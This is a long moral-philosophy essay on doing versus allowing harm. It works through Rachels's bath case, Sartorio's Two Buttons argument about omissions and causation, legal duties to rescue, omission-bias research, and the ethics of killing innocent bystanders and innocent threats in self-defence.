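For Foot, a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. Someone who lets the sequence run, or removes an obstacle to it, allows harm. She uses this distinction to explain why a person may divert a runaway tram from five people towards one, since doing so redirects a danger that already exists. Similarly, she says, we may not start a flood to stop a fire, but we may divert a flood to an area where fewer people would drown. The farmer with the sluice also diverted an existing flood, but in the wrong direction.

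In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) connected this distinction to the one between negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to help them. Breaking a negative duty usually takes more justification. Smith breaks a negative duty, while Jones breaks a positive one that comes from charity and the special care adults owe children. Foot sees no reason to call Jones's conduct less bad, but other circumstances could override the kind of duty Jones has, for example if five more children were drowning next door.

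She also discussed a case closer to Jones's, in which someone is about to feed a starving beggar but lets him die because researchers need bodies. In 1967 Foot was inclined to count this as breaking a negative duty, even though the person only withholds food, because he is aiming at the beggar's death. In the later essay she said that the omission is objectionable because of the intention to do evil, and that a person with this intention cannot justify himself by saying that he did not start the harm. Jones is also aiming at a death, so on the 1967 view he breaks the same kind of duty as Smith.

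*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) defends the claim that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. This claim does not settle how much to blame people who have no justification. Quinn compared break-ins by the police and by ordinary citizens. The police need less reason to enter a house without permission, so the owner's right against them is weaker, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. He thought that blame depends far more on people's motives and the harm they expect than on how easily other considerations could override the right. Smith and Jones can therefore deserve equal blame even though only Smith violates the child's right not to be killed.

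Quinn argued for the stronger right on the ground that people's bodies are their own. If others could injure a man whenever they gained more than he lost, he would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this shows only that some rights must take priority, and that nothing in Quinn's argument prevents these from being rights concerning the upper half of the body.

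Quinn's distinction between killing and letting die also makes Jones harder to classify. Quinn thinks an agent can kill through an object that acts for him. In his example, a passenger on a train to some people he wants to rescue sees someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train but doesn't, because he wants it to take him to the rescue. Quinn says the passenger kills the person on the track. He would only have let the person die if he had some other reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded someone else stopping it. Jones would certainly mind if someone else pulled the child out. Perhaps the bathwater serves him as the train serves the passenger, in which case his hope of gain helps to turn letting die into killing. The comparison seems strained, though, because the train carries the passenger towards his goal while the water just lies in the bath.

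Fiona Woollard has tried to fill the gap Howard-Snyder found. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, an agent does harm if a complete chain of "substantial" facts connects him to a harmful effect on something that belongs to the victim. Substantial facts are those suited to be part of a sequence, such as the fact that Smith pushed the child's head down. The fact that Jones did not reach into the bath is normally only a condition for the drowning.

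Woollard argues that our bodies and belongings are really ours only if others may not damage them or freely demand the use of them. We therefore need both a ban on doing harm and permission to allow it. Jones would have to rely on this permission to defend letting the child drown, but using his arms for a few seconds is about as small a demand as a rescue can make. Woollard could therefore blame him for refusing help he owed, without saying that he intruded on anything belonging to the child. The review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* argues that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

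Jonathan Bennett thought that the distinction, properly analysed, has no moral importance of its own. On his account, a person's relation to a death is positive if most of the ways he could have moved would have avoided it. The child would have lived if Smith had done almost anything else, but would still have died if Jones had sung, sat down or left the room. In one counterexample, from Quinn, a man's complete stillness lets dust settle and close a circuit, which sets off a fatal explosion. Almost any movement would save the victim, so Bennett has to count the man's stillness as positive, like Smith's drowning of the child, which seems wrong.

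But Bennett has a good answer to exploiters' common defence that the harm would have happened even if they had never been there. Someone who was never there could not have prevented it. Bennett said that only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem significantly like having had nothing to do with the harm.

Jones's moral position changes if he blocks someone else's attempt to rescue the child. Suppose a nanny hears the splash and Jones locks the door to keep her out. Under Foot's categories, this would probably still be a form of allowing, since he acts not on the child but on something that would have stopped the drowning. Jeff McMahan thinks it matters who provided the help. On his view, withdrawing one's own help can be merely letting someone die, but an enemy who whips away the net that a firefighter has placed under a falling man kills him. Matthew Hanser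 puts such cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved, and thinks them worse than letting die when the means of rescue don't belong to the agent. On either McMahan's or Hanser's view, locking the door is worse than watching. This seems right, because the child was about to get help that Jones had no claim to control.

### The plumber, the godfather and the aunt

Rachels gives Jones a plan to kill, a hope of gain and delight at the accident. The role of the gain is easier to see in three people who had no plan to hurt anyone. Each finds the child face down in the water and could easily save him. A plumber with nothing to gain carries on fixing the basin because he doesn't care whether the child lives. A godfather who will inherit thinks happily about the money as he watches, but he would have stood there anyway. An aunt will also inherit, and she would have pulled the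 child out at once if there had been no inheritance.

All three should save the child, and the money is no reason to let the child die. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that people's reasons for what they do usually affect what their conduct means to others, not whether it is permissible. On that view, the three omissions are equally impermissible, though the child's parents could resent them differently.

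The godfather's hope of gain does not influence what he does. It shows that he can be glad of a child's death, which is terrible, but his omission has the same explanation as the plumber's, so it would be odd to blame him more than the plumber for it. The aunt lets the child die solely to inherit. She is the only one of the three who exploits the accident while it is happening. The godfather starts to exploit it when he claims the money.

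It is less clear that the aunt is worse than the plumber. She won't give up an inheritance of, say, £500,000 to save the child, but the plumber won't give up a minute of his time. The plumber cares less about the child, judged by what each would have to be offered to act. But the aunt needs the child to die. If he coughed and began to breathe, the plumber wouldn't mind, but she would be disappointed and might be tempted to make sure he died.

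The motive seems to affect what the aunt is to blame for more than how much she is to blame. Like the plumber, she is to blame for leaving a child to drown, but she is also to blame for using the child's death to make money. Whether this makes her more blameworthy overall than the plumber depends on how bad his indifference is, and it is very bad.

### What a court would do with Jones

In most common-law countries Jones commits no crime merely by watching. None of the usual exceptions (status, undertaking and causing the peril) clearly applies to him, since courts do not normally recognise a duty to rescue a cousin. If he was looking after the child that evening, he would have a duty and could be guilty of murder, as parents can be if they deliberately starve their children. He would probably also have a duty if the child slipped because Jones startled him by opening the door. In *R v Miller*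 (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then done nothing about it. A few American states require bystanders to help, but the penalties are light, such as Vermont's fine of up to $100.

A prosecutor might do better by charging Jones with attempted murder on the basis of his plan. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is guilty of an attempt if he takes a substantial step towards a crime with the purpose of committing it. The Code's examples of such steps include lying in wait and searching for the intended victim, so creeping into the bathroom to drown the child may be enough. Jones never abandoned his plan, since he stood ready to carry it out. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which makes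 a conviction less certain. In either system, the prosecutor would have to prove what Jones meant to do when he opened the door.

Germany and France have general duties to rescue. A German who fails to give necessary and reasonable help in an accident faces up to a year in prison or a fine. The penalty is far heavier for a "guarantor", someone with a special legal duty to prevent the harm, such as a parent or a babysitter. A guarantor who lets a child die for money can be guilty of murder, because greed is one of the motives that make a killing murder in German law. The court may reduce the sentence for an omission. In France, anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger, when he could do so without risk, faces up to five years in prison, or seven if the victim is under fifteen. The French offence would cover Jones, the plumber, the godfather and the aunt.

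Jones might still get the money. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, because nobody should profit from his own wrong. That principle seems broad enough to cover Jones, but most later rules are narrower. The Uniform Probate Code, a model for American state laws, disqualifies someone who "feloniously and intentionally kills" the person whose property he would inherit. If Jones had no duty to save the child, he is not a killer in this sense, and a conviction for attempted murder would not make him one. The German rule that could disinherit the nephew also covers attempts, so Jones could lose his inheritance there because of what he did before the child slipped. These rules probably would not disinherit the aunt, even though she let the child die for the money, because she had no plan to kill him and no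 special duty to him.

### How people judge acts and omissions

Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron published a well-known study of it in 1991. In one of their stories, a tennis player called John is about to play the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that a restaurant's salad dressing contains something that will make Lendl ill. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when Lendl orders it himself. He wants the same result in both versions, but participants often judged the recommendation more immoral. Those who did tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes.

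Some philosophers suspect that such judgements depend on wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the first plan as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same plan as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. Perhaps killing seems worse than letting die only because people think of one as a loss and the other as a missed gain.

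Kamm replies with a case in which a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes reaches the town, and a healthy person is blocking the road. All six stand to lose lives they now have, but it still seems wrong to run over the one to save the five.

*Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* describes two experiments, with 40 volunteers in each, on people who profit from harm. Participants judged choices between more money for the decider with more electric shocks for a stranger, and less money with fewer shocks. One option took effect by default if the decider did nothing. The decider switched from the default in half the trials and left it in place in the other half, and the researchers matched the amounts of money and numbers of shocks across the two halves. Participants rated each choice on a scale from blameworthy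 to praiseworthy, making 124 ratings each in one experiment and 60 in the other.

Their ratings depended on both the harm and whether the decider had acted. The researchers attribute omission bias mainly to causation, because people see someone who acts as more of a cause of the harm than someone who lets it happen. An important difference from the bathroom case is that the default shocks were part of a choice the researchers had given the decider, not an independent accident already under way.

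The researchers also varied the deciders' characters. Some would inflict an extra shock for about £0.40, while others wanted about £2.43. The researchers expected participants to blame someone more for accepting less money to cause the same pain, and by that standard the plumber is worse than the aunt. Bad character amplified the effect of the consequences on participants' judgements. This somewhat supports Nesbitt's suspicion about Rachels's pair, since readers already know that Jones is a would-be murderer when they judge what he does at the bath.

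People's moral judgements may also partly explain their causal ones. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that moral judgements affect whether people describe conduct as doing or allowing. Someone disgusted by Jones may therefore be more likely to say that he killed the child. Bonicalzi and De Caro also cite evidence that people are as likely to call omissions causes as they are to call actions causes, though they may think omissions less causally relevant. If omissions get less blame because they seem to contribute less, this should reduce Jones's blame very little, since the child's life depended entirely on whether he reached into the bath.

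## The two workers who let a chemical plant explode

Jones could have saved his cousin without help, but people often can't prevent a disaster alone. Sartorio rejects the causal requirement because of a case in which two workers could have prevented an explosion only by acting together.

In Sartorio's case Two Buttons, a dangerous chemical is leaking at a plant, which will explode unless someone seals the room within two seconds. To seal it, two workers in different rooms must press their buttons at the same moment. Call them Anna, who has button A, and Ben, who has button B. Preventing accidents is their job and both know what to do, but they have no time to contact each other. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes.

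In another version, Two Buttons-One Stuck, a safety mechanism replaces Ben. It is supposed to press button B automatically, but the button jams. Anna doesn't know about the jam and again decides to keep reading.

### Sartorio's argument

Sartorio thinks that Anna is responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons but not in Two Buttons-One Stuck, although her omission plays the same causal role in both. Her argument has six steps:

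1. Anna is responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons.
2. When the other button jams, Anna's failure to press hers does not cause the explosion.
3. If her failure is not a cause when the other button jams, it is not a cause in Two Buttons either.
4. So her failure to press the button does not cause the explosion in Two Buttons.
5. Nothing else that Anna does or fails to do causes it.
6. So a person can be responsible for an outcome without causing it.

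To support the first premise, Sartorio supposes that Anna could excuse herself by pointing out that Ben didn't press his button, so pressing hers would have been useless. Ben could then say the same about Anna. Each would escape responsibility because the other had behaved just as badly, and nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened only because two people ignored their duty. Sartorio thinks this can't be right. She compares Anna and Ben to the members of a gang, who share responsibility for a robbery.

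She thinks a jammed button does excuse Anna, because a mechanical failure can give rise to moral luck. If the wind deflects a gunman's bullet and lightning kills his target at the same moment, he is responsible only for trying to kill. Similarly, Anna is responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion. Excusing her doesn't make two wrongs cancel out, since a machine can't do wrong. Someone who denies that luck affects responsibility might hold her responsible in both versions. The argument would still work, because it depends only on her being responsible in Two Buttons.

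The second premise is about causation. The best reason to say that Anna's omission caused the explosion when the other button jammed is that the plant would have been safe if she had pressed hers and the other had worked. But the same reasoning applies to a case Sartorio takes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a bather doesn't try to save a drowning child and sharks would have stopped him if he had. The child would have lived if the bather had jumped in and there had been no sharks. If that makes his omission a cause of the death, adding a concrete wall, strong currents and explosives to the water would not change this. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who left an inoperable tumour alone would have caused his patient's death, even if he knew that surgery was hopeless.

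Sartorio shows that this reasoning can connect almost any omission to almost any later event. Suppose she doesn't carry an umbrella to work in Wisconsin, and the next day a friend's plant dies in Argentina. The plant would have lived if she had carried the umbrella and a man called Larry had been disposed to fly out and water the plant whenever she carried it. This is worse than the problem about the Queen of England, whose failure to water a plant at least has something to do with its death. The reasoning would also make each omission sufficient for the result by itself, since one unpressed button is enough for the explosion.

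Sartorio supports the third premise by imagining two rocks that hit a window at the same time. Whether a person or an automatic catapult threw one rock makes no difference to whether the other helped break the glass. Similarly, whether a person or a machine failed to press button B should make no difference to what Anna's omission causes. Sartorio adds that the main theories of causation are likely to treat the two cases alike. A theory that treats causes as sufficient conditions for their effects would probably count Anna's omission as a cause in both cases, while a theory that requires an effect to depend on its cause would count it as a cause in neither.

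So some theorists could accept the third premise and reject the second. They might point to the two merging fires, which courts count as causes. But each fire reaches the house and burns it, whereas an unpressed button does nothing to the chemical. Anyone who calls Anna's omission a cause therefore needs a reason not to say the same about the umbrella.

The fifth premise is easier to defend. Anna also failed to cast a magic spell that would have saved the plant, but so did everyone else. Even if that omission were a cause, it could not explain why she is responsible.

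### The replacement principle

The unpressed buttons must have had something to do with the explosion, since pressing both would have prevented it. Sartorio suggests that the cause was the failure to press both buttons. She writes this failure as F(A ∧ B), which is equivalent to F(A) ∨ F(B), where F(A) is Anna's failure to press her button and F(B) is Ben's. The failure to press both occurs whenever at least one of them fails to press, which in the circumstances is exactly when the plant explodes.

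She compares this to a concertgoer who offends his neighbour by not clapping. Moving only one hand would not have helped, so the neighbour takes offence at his failure to move both together.

Anna's failure guarantees the joint failure, and the joint failure causes the explosion, but Anna's failure does not cause it. This may seem odd. Sartorio replies with the example of a girl called Suzy, who cries because she has just learned that her grandfather is mortal. She doesn't know that he died a moment ago. His death guarantees that he was mortal, but it isn't why she is crying.

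Sartorio can then replace the causal requirement with a principle she calls Causal Transmits Moral. When an agent is responsible for an outcome, this is because "the agent is responsible for something that caused the outcome". The cause can be the agent's own act or omission, or the behaviour of a group. The agent must also meet other conditions, such as being able to foresee roughly what will happen.

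In Two Buttons, the joint failure depends entirely on two people behaving badly, so Sartorio holds both responsible for it, and therefore for the explosion it caused. In Two Buttons-One Stuck, the joint failure still causes the explosion, but Anna isn't responsible for it because the other button jammed. Sartorio says only that the mechanical failure "somehow" seems to remove Anna's responsibility, and leaves a full explanation to a theory of moral luck. This is the weakest part of Sartorio's account, because the principle gives different answers in the two cases only if we already know what Anna is responsible for.

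The principle is still useful when many people fail to act. Suppose a bad candidate beats a good one by 30 votes to 20, while 50 people who prefer the good candidate stay at home. One more vote for the good candidate would not have changed the result, but eleven more would have. Sartorio suggests that each abstainer may be responsible for those votes being missing, and therefore for the result. Similarly, if the town in the flood example would have evacuated only after two calls, the woman on the ridge could not excuse herself by pointing to another witness who also kept quiet.

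### The worker who expects an insurance payment

Suppose Anna has an insurance policy that will pay her if the plant is destroyed, and she leaves her button unpressed because she wants the money. She was already responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons, and Ben, who only wants to finish his magazine, is still responsible for it too. But Anna is now also to blame for using a disaster to make money, like the aunt who lets the child drown for an inheritance.

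If the other button has jammed, the policy gives her a reason to want the explosion but no more power over it. Sartorio says that what an agent knows or believes does not affect the causal powers of her acts and omissions, and the same seems true of what she hopes for. Her hope also doesn't make her responsible for the two buttons' failure to go down together. She is to blame for deciding to let the plant explode for money, but not for the explosion, and collecting the payment doesn't change this.

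She may still deserve more blame than Ben does in Two Buttons. He is responsible for an explosion and she isn't, but he might have been horrified by it, while she was counting on it. On a quality-of-will view, her greed could easily outweigh his laziness.

Anna would be responsible for the explosion if she had jammed the other button herself, or had skipped its last inspection knowing that it might fail. The policy might be her motive, but she would be responsible because she jammed the button or skipped the inspection. If instead she learns, through no fault of her own, that the button has jammed and nobody can free it in time, she has no reason to press hers, so she can hope for the money without even being to blame for failing to try.

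### Whittle's defence of the causal requirement

Whittle (2017), in *Responsibility in Context*, agrees with Sartorio about when Anna is responsible, but thinks the causal requirement can explain why. She rejects the premise that Anna's omission has the same causal role in both cases, holding that it causes the explosion in Two Buttons but not when the other button jams.

Her defence relies on causal contextualism, the view that a causal claim can be true in one context and false in another. Suppose a patient needs at least 100 mg of a drug to survive and gets exactly that much. The dose saved him compared with no drug, but made no difference compared with 200 mg. The claim that the dose caused his survival may therefore be right in a war zone with hardly any medicine but wrong in a rich hospital that normally gives 200 mg.

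Whittle applies this to the plant using structural equations, in which variables represent things that could have gone differently. Let A be 1 if Anna presses her button and 0 if she doesn't, let B be the same for Ben, and let E be 1 if the plant explodes and 0 if it doesn't. Then E = 0 if and only if A = 1 and B = 1. In Two Buttons, A and B are both 0, so changing A alone leaves E at 1. But when testing A with this method, we can set B to 1, because changing B alone wouldn't have changed the result either. With B at 1, the plant explodes if A is 0 but not if A is 1, so Anna's omission is a cause. By the same test, so is Ben's.

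The equations for the jammed button have the same form, so they can't distinguish the two cases. Whittle distinguishes them by asking which possibilities are serious enough to count as variables. Ben could have changed his mind at the last moment, and pressing the button was his job. The jammed button would have stayed jammed without a mechanic. She therefore treats the jam as part of the background, which means that nothing Anna could do makes a difference.

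Whittle also doubts that the important difference is between people and machines. In one of her cases, the only shark near the drowning child is old, lazy and well fed, so the bather would probably have saved the child if he had tried. He seems responsible for the death even though the obstacle was natural. Similarly, if button B had, right up to the explosion, a 30 per cent chance of working, Anna's omission made the explosion more likely and she may be responsible for it. Sartorio could reply that a shark that might have done nothing is not comparable to a button that has jammed.

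Whittle's own account has trouble with people whose behavior is certain. She imagines a version of Two Buttons in which the other worker is so lazy that there is no chance he will press his button. She still counts his pressing it as a serious possibility, because he ought to have pressed it. But she thinks Anna is excused if Anna knows for certain that he won't. Now suppose that Anna and Ben both have insurance policies, and each is certain that the other won't press the button because he or she wants the payout. By Whittle's reasoning, each could treat the other's omission as fixed, so neither would be responsible for the explosion. Sartorio's argument about two wrongs was meant to rule out that result.

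Whittle might answer that nobody can be so certain about a colleague, a doubt she raises herself. To defend the causal requirement, she needs a good reason to treat the jam as fixed and Ben's choice as open, without first assuming that Anna is responsible for the explosion. She thinks facts about probabilities, abilities and the duties of the job can provide one. That would avoid circularity, but duties would then help determine what causes what, and many people want causation to be settled before any moral judgement.

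### The thirsty traveller

An older puzzle also tests whether it matters that a person interferes rather than an accident. In 1925 James McLaughlin described a traveller about to enter a desert. An enemy secretly empties his water keg and puts salt in it. A thief who also wants him dead later steals the keg, thinking it contains water, and the traveller dies of thirst. McLaughlin asked who killed the traveller.

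Talbert, in *Responsibility without Causation, Luck, and Dying of Thirst*, describes how the answer changes with the details. Hart and Honoré replaced the salt with poison and thought that neither person had clearly caused the death, since the poison never reached the traveller and the thief took away only something deadly. J. L. Mackie thought the thief had caused it, because the traveller died of thirst, not poison. Talbert finds this more convincing if the poison is slow and the water would have kept the traveller alive for a while.

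In a later paper, Sartorio concluded that in the version with salt, neither the enemy nor the thief caused the death. The cause was the fact that someone had either replaced the water or stolen the keg. She argued for this partly by changing the enemy's motive. Suppose the enemy is really the traveller's best friend, who can't stop the journey or the theft, and he empties the keg so that the thief will die of thirst. He doesn't seem to cause his friend's death. If changing his motive doesn't change his causal role, the enemy doesn't cause the death either. By the same reasoning, Anna's insurance policy can't turn her omission into a cause. Someone convinced that the enemy killed the traveller could reply that the friend killed him too, unintentionally.

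Sartorio thought the enemy might still be responsible for the death, perhaps alone, because he had already ensured that the traveller would have no water when the thief acted. But she expected people to say that the enemy is not responsible if lightning destroys the keg before anyone can steal it. Talbert can't see why lightning should excuse the enemy if a thief doesn't. Since he doubts that the enemy is responsible in the lightning case, he doubts it in the original case too.

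If Talbert is right, Sartorio's distinction between Ben and a jammed button may also fail. But to use this against her, he would have to explain why nobody should answer for an explosion that two people could easily have prevented by doing their jobs, and his doubt about lightning doesn't explain that.

Other philosophers dispute the puzzle itself. Kahn (2024), in *The Thirsty Traveler and Luck-Free Moral Luck*, argues that Sartorio's account of the puzzle's causes fails. Bernstein, in *Moral Luck and Deviant Causation*, connects the puzzle to the tendency to hold people less than fully responsible for harms that come about differently than they intended. Neither the enemy's plan nor the thief's works quite as he expected.

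### Does causing the outcome add to blame?

Graham (2018), in *Sartorio on Omissions and Responsibility for Outcomes*, questions the assumption that people are sometimes to blame for outcomes. He uses a pair of cases from Peter van Inwagen in which a witness sees someone robbing and beating a man but, out of fear and laziness, doesn't call the police. The phone works in one case, while in the other the lines are down and the witness doesn't know it. Sartorio and van Inwagen hold the witness responsible for not calling the police if the phone works, but only for not trying to call if the lines are down.

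Graham thinks the victim should resent the witness equally in both versions, since telling the victim that the phones were down would be a feeble excuse. Normally, someone who is to blame for more things deserves more blame, as when a person forgets both a birthday and an anniversary. Since the witness deserves the same blame in both versions, Graham concludes that the witness is to blame for the same thing in both, namely failing to try. Applied to the plant, this would make Anna blameworthy in both versions for not trying to press her button, but never for the explosion, so Sartorio's first premise would be false.

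The obvious reply uses Zimmerman's distinction between how much blame people deserve and what they deserve it for. Graham rejects it because he sees no important difference between resenting someone a certain amount for one thing and resenting them the same amount for two. That is plausible if blame consists only of such feelings. But Rolffs's two assassins have different duties after they shoot. For his objection to succeed, Graham would have to show that such differences have nothing to do with blame, not just that the two assassins deserve equal resentment.

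Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, defends a similar view while leaving room for responsibility. He argues that resentment is a response to moral affronts, which are roughly failures to show other people proper regard. Malice is an affront, but a death or an explosion is not, and neither is the mere fact that someone caused it. Learning about the sharks therefore gives us no reason to think better of the bather. Talbert accepts that someone is to blame for an outcome if this only means that their blameworthy motives led to it, but he denies that the outcome makes them deserve more blame.

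People do blame others more when things turn out badly. Talbert explains this partly by a tendency to see disregard where there is none, especially after a bad result. He also considers an argument from Gerald Lang in which Dylan and Akira each choose at random between two buttons, knowing that either will hurt someone innocent. Dylan's button kills ten people and Akira's breaks one person's arm. Lang thinks Dylan is more blameworthy because what happened makes his intention worse. Talbert agrees that Dylan's intention is more regrettable, given what it led to, but not that it shows less regard for others. Talbert's view will win unless Lang or someone else can explain how Dylan's intention could become more disrespectful than Akira's identical one merely because Dylan picked the unlucky button.

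If Talbert is right, insured Anna deserves the same blame whether Ben ignores his button or a machine fails to press it. But this would not settle who should compensate the people living near the plant. Talbert suggests that someone whose malice led to a harm may owe the victim compensation, even if causing the harm didn't make that person more blameworthy. If Sartorio is right about causation, a strict rule that only those who caused the explosion must pay would exempt both workers in Two Buttons. Her replacement principle would give the neighbours a better claim, because they could hold Anna and Ben responsible for the joint failure that caused the explosion.

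## The bystander who is used and the bystander who hopes to gain

Anna and Ben had a duty to prevent accidents at the plant, but most people near a disaster are there only by chance. Someone in danger may exploit a bystander, for example by using them as a shield, or the bystander may exploit the danger. Writers on the ethics of self-defence discuss both kinds of case.

Suppose heavy rain loosens a boulder, which rolls down a hillside towards a hiker called Vera. Paul, a passer-by, is standing on the bank just above her.

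Paul is an innocent bystander because he neither poses a threat to Vera nor is to blame for the one she faces. Most writers agree that Vera may not kill Paul to save her own life, but they disagree about who counts as an innocent bystander and why that status protects him.

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, counts Paul as a bystander to Vera's danger if he has no causal part in it. She leaves open whether someone with a very small part might count too. In her view, people have a right not to be killed, other things being equal, and the fact that Vera can survive only by killing Paul doesn't make other things unequal. In most of her examples a villain creates the danger, but she thinks it makes no difference if nature does.

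She applies this rule only when one life is at stake on each side. If the boulder were rolling towards five hikers, she would let someone turn it towards Paul, though she wouldn't allow every way of killing him to save the five.

The philosopher Helen Frowe defines bystanders more narrowly in *Defensive Killing* (2014). McMahan explains in *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018) that Frowe counts Paul as a bystander only if his actions, movements and presence do not endanger Vera, his presence does not reduce the number of ways Vera may permissibly defend herself, and harming him would help her.

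### Three ways to wrong a bystander

Thomson describes three ways Vera might wrong Paul to save herself. She could lever the boulder onto a new course that runs over him, which makes him a substitute victim. She could shove him in front of it so that his body stops it, which uses him. Or she could escape across a footbridge that holds only one person while Paul is already on it, causing him to fall into the ravine. Thomson calls this riding roughshod over a bystander. If Vera holds Paul up as a shield, she both uses him and makes him a substitute.

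Vera needs Paul only when she uses him. If he vanished just before she acted, she could still lever the boulder aside or run across the bridge, but she could not shove him. McMahan quotes a similar distinction Warren Quinn drew between harmful agency that benefits from the victim's presence and harmful agency that aims to remove an obstacle the victim presents. Quinn suggested that the first is harder to justify. Later writers call the first opportunistic or exploitative harming and the second eliminative harming.

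If Vera shoves Paul in front of the boulder, the harm is opportunistic. If she shakes the bridge to tip him off before she crosses, it is eliminative. If she just runs onto the bridge and he falls, his death is a side effect that she foresees but does not intend.

Thomson doubts that using people is especially bad. She imagines a workman on a subway track as a train approaches. He could drag a colleague out of an alcove and take his place, crush the colleague by forcing his way in, or push a colleague in front of the train to stop it. She thinks these are equally bad, although only the last uses anyone. She answers the objection that using people shows a lack of respect by arguing that crushing the colleague is hardly more respectful, since the workman behaves as if the man weren't there.

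She does think some ways of using people are far worse than other killings. In one of her cases, villains starve a prisoner and then put a plump baby in the dungeon. Eating the baby would be inexcusable, while someone who panicked and turned a trolley onto a bystander might have an excuse. But the difference may have more to do with eating a baby than with using people in general.

### Innocent threats

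Now suppose, in an example from Robert Nozick, that there is no boulder and the wind blows Paul off a ledge above Vera. Unless she destroys him with a ray gun, he will crush her to death and survive because her body will break his fall. Philosophers call Paul an innocent threat because he will kill Vera through no fault or choice of his own. Many people think she is allowed to fire, even though Paul is no more to blame than he was on the bank.

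| What Vera does | Would it work if Paul weren't there? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shoves Paul in front of the boulder | No | Opportunistic |
| Levers the boulder onto him | Yes | Side effect |
| Runs onto the bridge, knowing he will fall | Yes | Side effect |
| Shakes him off the bridge, then crosses | Yes | Eliminative |
| Destroys him as he falls on her | Yes | Eliminative |

Jonathan Quong uses the contrast between opportunistic and eliminative harming to explain why Vera may kill the falling Paul but not shove the standing one. He thinks people may give their own lives extra weight, and that this sometimes lets them kill a person who still has a right not to be killed. He limits this permission with the means principle. As *The Scope of the Means Principle* sets it out, it is wrong to harm someone by using his body, or anything else to which he has a rightful prior claim, unless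 he has consented or has a duty to suffer the harm. Quong tests whether an act uses someone by asking whether it could succeed if that person and his property were absent. Vera would be safe if the falling Paul didn't exist, so she doesn't use him by killing him.

Paul's life matters as much to him as Vera's does to her. Quong's view therefore allows Paul to fight back, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) entry points out. If he had a ray gun too, each could permissibly try to kill the other. Thomson rejects this result. She thinks the falling Paul will violate Vera's right not to be killed, even though he is not at fault and isn't doing anything, and that he therefore has no right against her defence.

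Shaking Paul off the footbridge seems wrong even though it is eliminative, which is a problem for Quong. He answers that Paul has a claim to the space he occupies, so Vera would be using something of his. This answer makes the principle depend on property, which has strange results. Suppose the boulder is heading for fifteen hikers, and a rescuer can turn it towards Paul with Paul's own crowbar or towards three other people with a branch that nobody owns. A case in *The Scope of the Means Principle* shows that Quong would have to forbid turning it towards Paul but could still allow turning it towards the three. Paul's ownership of the crowbar would then make it permissible to kill three people when the rescuer could have killed one.

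Frowe, by contrast, says that someone who blocks an escape is not a bystander, because his presence endangers the victim. If Paul stood on the bridge out of malice, he would clearly be contributing to Vera's danger, and an innocent Paul in the same spot plays the same causal role. Frowe calls him an indirect threat, meaning someone who endangers Vera but will not kill her, whereas the falling Paul is a direct threat.

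On Frowe's definitions, killing a bystander is always exploitative and killing a direct threat is eliminative. This distinction is supposed to explain why only killing the threat can be permissible when one life is at stake on each side. McMahan points out that her definitions depart from ordinary usage. People call children who live beside a military target "innocent bystanders", but they don't fit her definition because an attack would kill them as a side effect.

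### Are innocent threats and bystanders morally equivalent?

In 1994 Michael Otsuka argued that Vera may not kill the falling Paul either. It is wrong to kill an innocent bystander to save one person, and Otsuka saw no morally significant difference between a bystander and someone who is not responsible for the threat he poses. Neither has done anything to lose the right not to be killed. McMahan published a similar argument the same year.

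Frowe replied that Otsuka had overlooked the difference between exploiting people and eliminating them. McMahan thinks this objection is only about wording, because he can restate the argument without mentioning bystanders. It then starts from people who block an escape. Shaking Paul off the bridge is an eliminative killing, and Frowe agrees that it is wrong. Destroying him as he falls is also eliminative, so Frowe needs some other reason to treat the two killings differently.

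Frowe's reason is that people have a particularly strong duty to stop their own bodies from killing anyone. If Paul could steer away from Vera as he fell, he would have to do so even at a serious cost to himself, and if he can't, Vera may impose that cost on him. Frowe doesn't think he would have to give up his life, but she argues that the harm beyond what he has a duty to bear is small enough, compared with Vera's death, for Vera to inflict it as the lesser evil.

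McMahan objects that Paul has no control over where he falls, so he can't have a duty not to fall on Vera, and nobody can enforce a duty he doesn't have. He also tests the idea that a person's own body has special importance. Suppose a villain will drop one of two unconscious captives on an innocent person. McMahan doesn't think either captive has to pay the villain to drop the other one instead.

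McMahan then varies the timing. Suppose Paul lands on Vera and, instead of killing her at once, ruins a vital organ. A surgeon arrives a moment later and could save her only by taking the same organ from Paul, which would kill him. McMahan thinks taking the organ is plainly forbidden. But Frowe's view would have permitted the surgeon to kill Paul a moment earlier, while he was still falling. McMahan can't see why a moment should matter so much, so he concludes that killing Paul in mid-air was wrong too.

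He admits that most people would probably disagree with him about the fall. He suggests that they are confusing an excuse with a permission, or extending to Paul what they rightly believe about murderers. He may be right, but the same doubt applies to his other cases. Someone who is sure that Vera may fire could take the surgeon's case as proof that the difference between eliminating and exploiting Paul matters a great deal, even when only a moment separates the two.

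Frowe also appeals to an easier case, in which Vera can step aside and let Paul hit the ground. Nearly everyone would allow this, and Frowe thinks it differs from using the ray gun only in trivial ways. McMahan replies convincingly that Vera lets Paul die if she steps aside, because she is only refusing to be his cushion, but kills him if she fires.

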